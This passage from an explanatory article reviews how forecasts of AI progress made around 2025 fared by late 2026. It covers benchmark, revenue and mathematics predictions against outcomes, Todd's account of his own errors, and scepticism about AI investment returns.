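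The gains came largely from methods already in use. Todd lists four drivers he identified in March 2025: training on more data with more computing power, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), letting models work longer on each question, and wrapping them in software that lets them act as agents. All four have kept working. The prediction of an early stall has therefore been wrong for the whole period from 2022 to late 2026, and sceptics who still expect one need to explain why it would come now.

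The AAAI majority may yet be right, since the question had no deadline and there is no test for AGI. But some of the reasoning behind their answer looks weaker. In the same survey, 61.8% of respondents thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning explicit logic and rules. Models based mainly on neural networks now solve research problems, although formalising a proof, as Astra did, still uses symbolic methods to check it.

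### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd, a writer who argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, checked in October 2026 how his and other people's forecasts had fared. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, though their forecasts were fairly accurate if "six months" was read as six to eighteen months.

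| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
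| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of about 0.86, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Schmidt, an executive with investments in the industry, was right to predict such progress in July 2025, a forecast that Marcus, an independent and longstanding critic of AGI hype, called "pure fantasy".

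Todd gave two reasons for his errors. He had expected a rise from 2% to 4% to be followed later by a rise from 10% to 12%, when a steady exponential trend would take the score from 10% to 20%. Starting from 2%, four additions of two points give 10%, while four doublings give 32%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, but it can leave a cautious forecast far too low before then. He had also hedged between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it, and the faster trend continued.

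This exercise is limited evidence because Todd chose which forecasts to revisit, and his earliest ones were informal. More importantly, the period starts in 2025, when progress had already sped up, so it can't show that the optimists of 2022 or 2023 were right. Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and suggested that AGI might come as soon as 2025, and progress in 2026 can't make that date correct. The period does include the disappointment over GPT-5, which many people took as a sign that progress was slowing, but FrontierMath scores reached 40% within five months of that launch.

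The forecasts also measure different things. AI capabilities exceeded nearly everyone's expectations. Revenue also exceeded the superforecasters' predictions, though Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. The cautious forecasters were right about the wider economy, where Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

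Even the strong revenue is weak evidence of whether investors have paid a sensible price. Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, expected investors to lose out even if generative AI lived up to the hype, as those in railways and internet companies had. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. By the time Haigh wrote, its sales and profits had grown, but it was no longer among the fifty most valuable.
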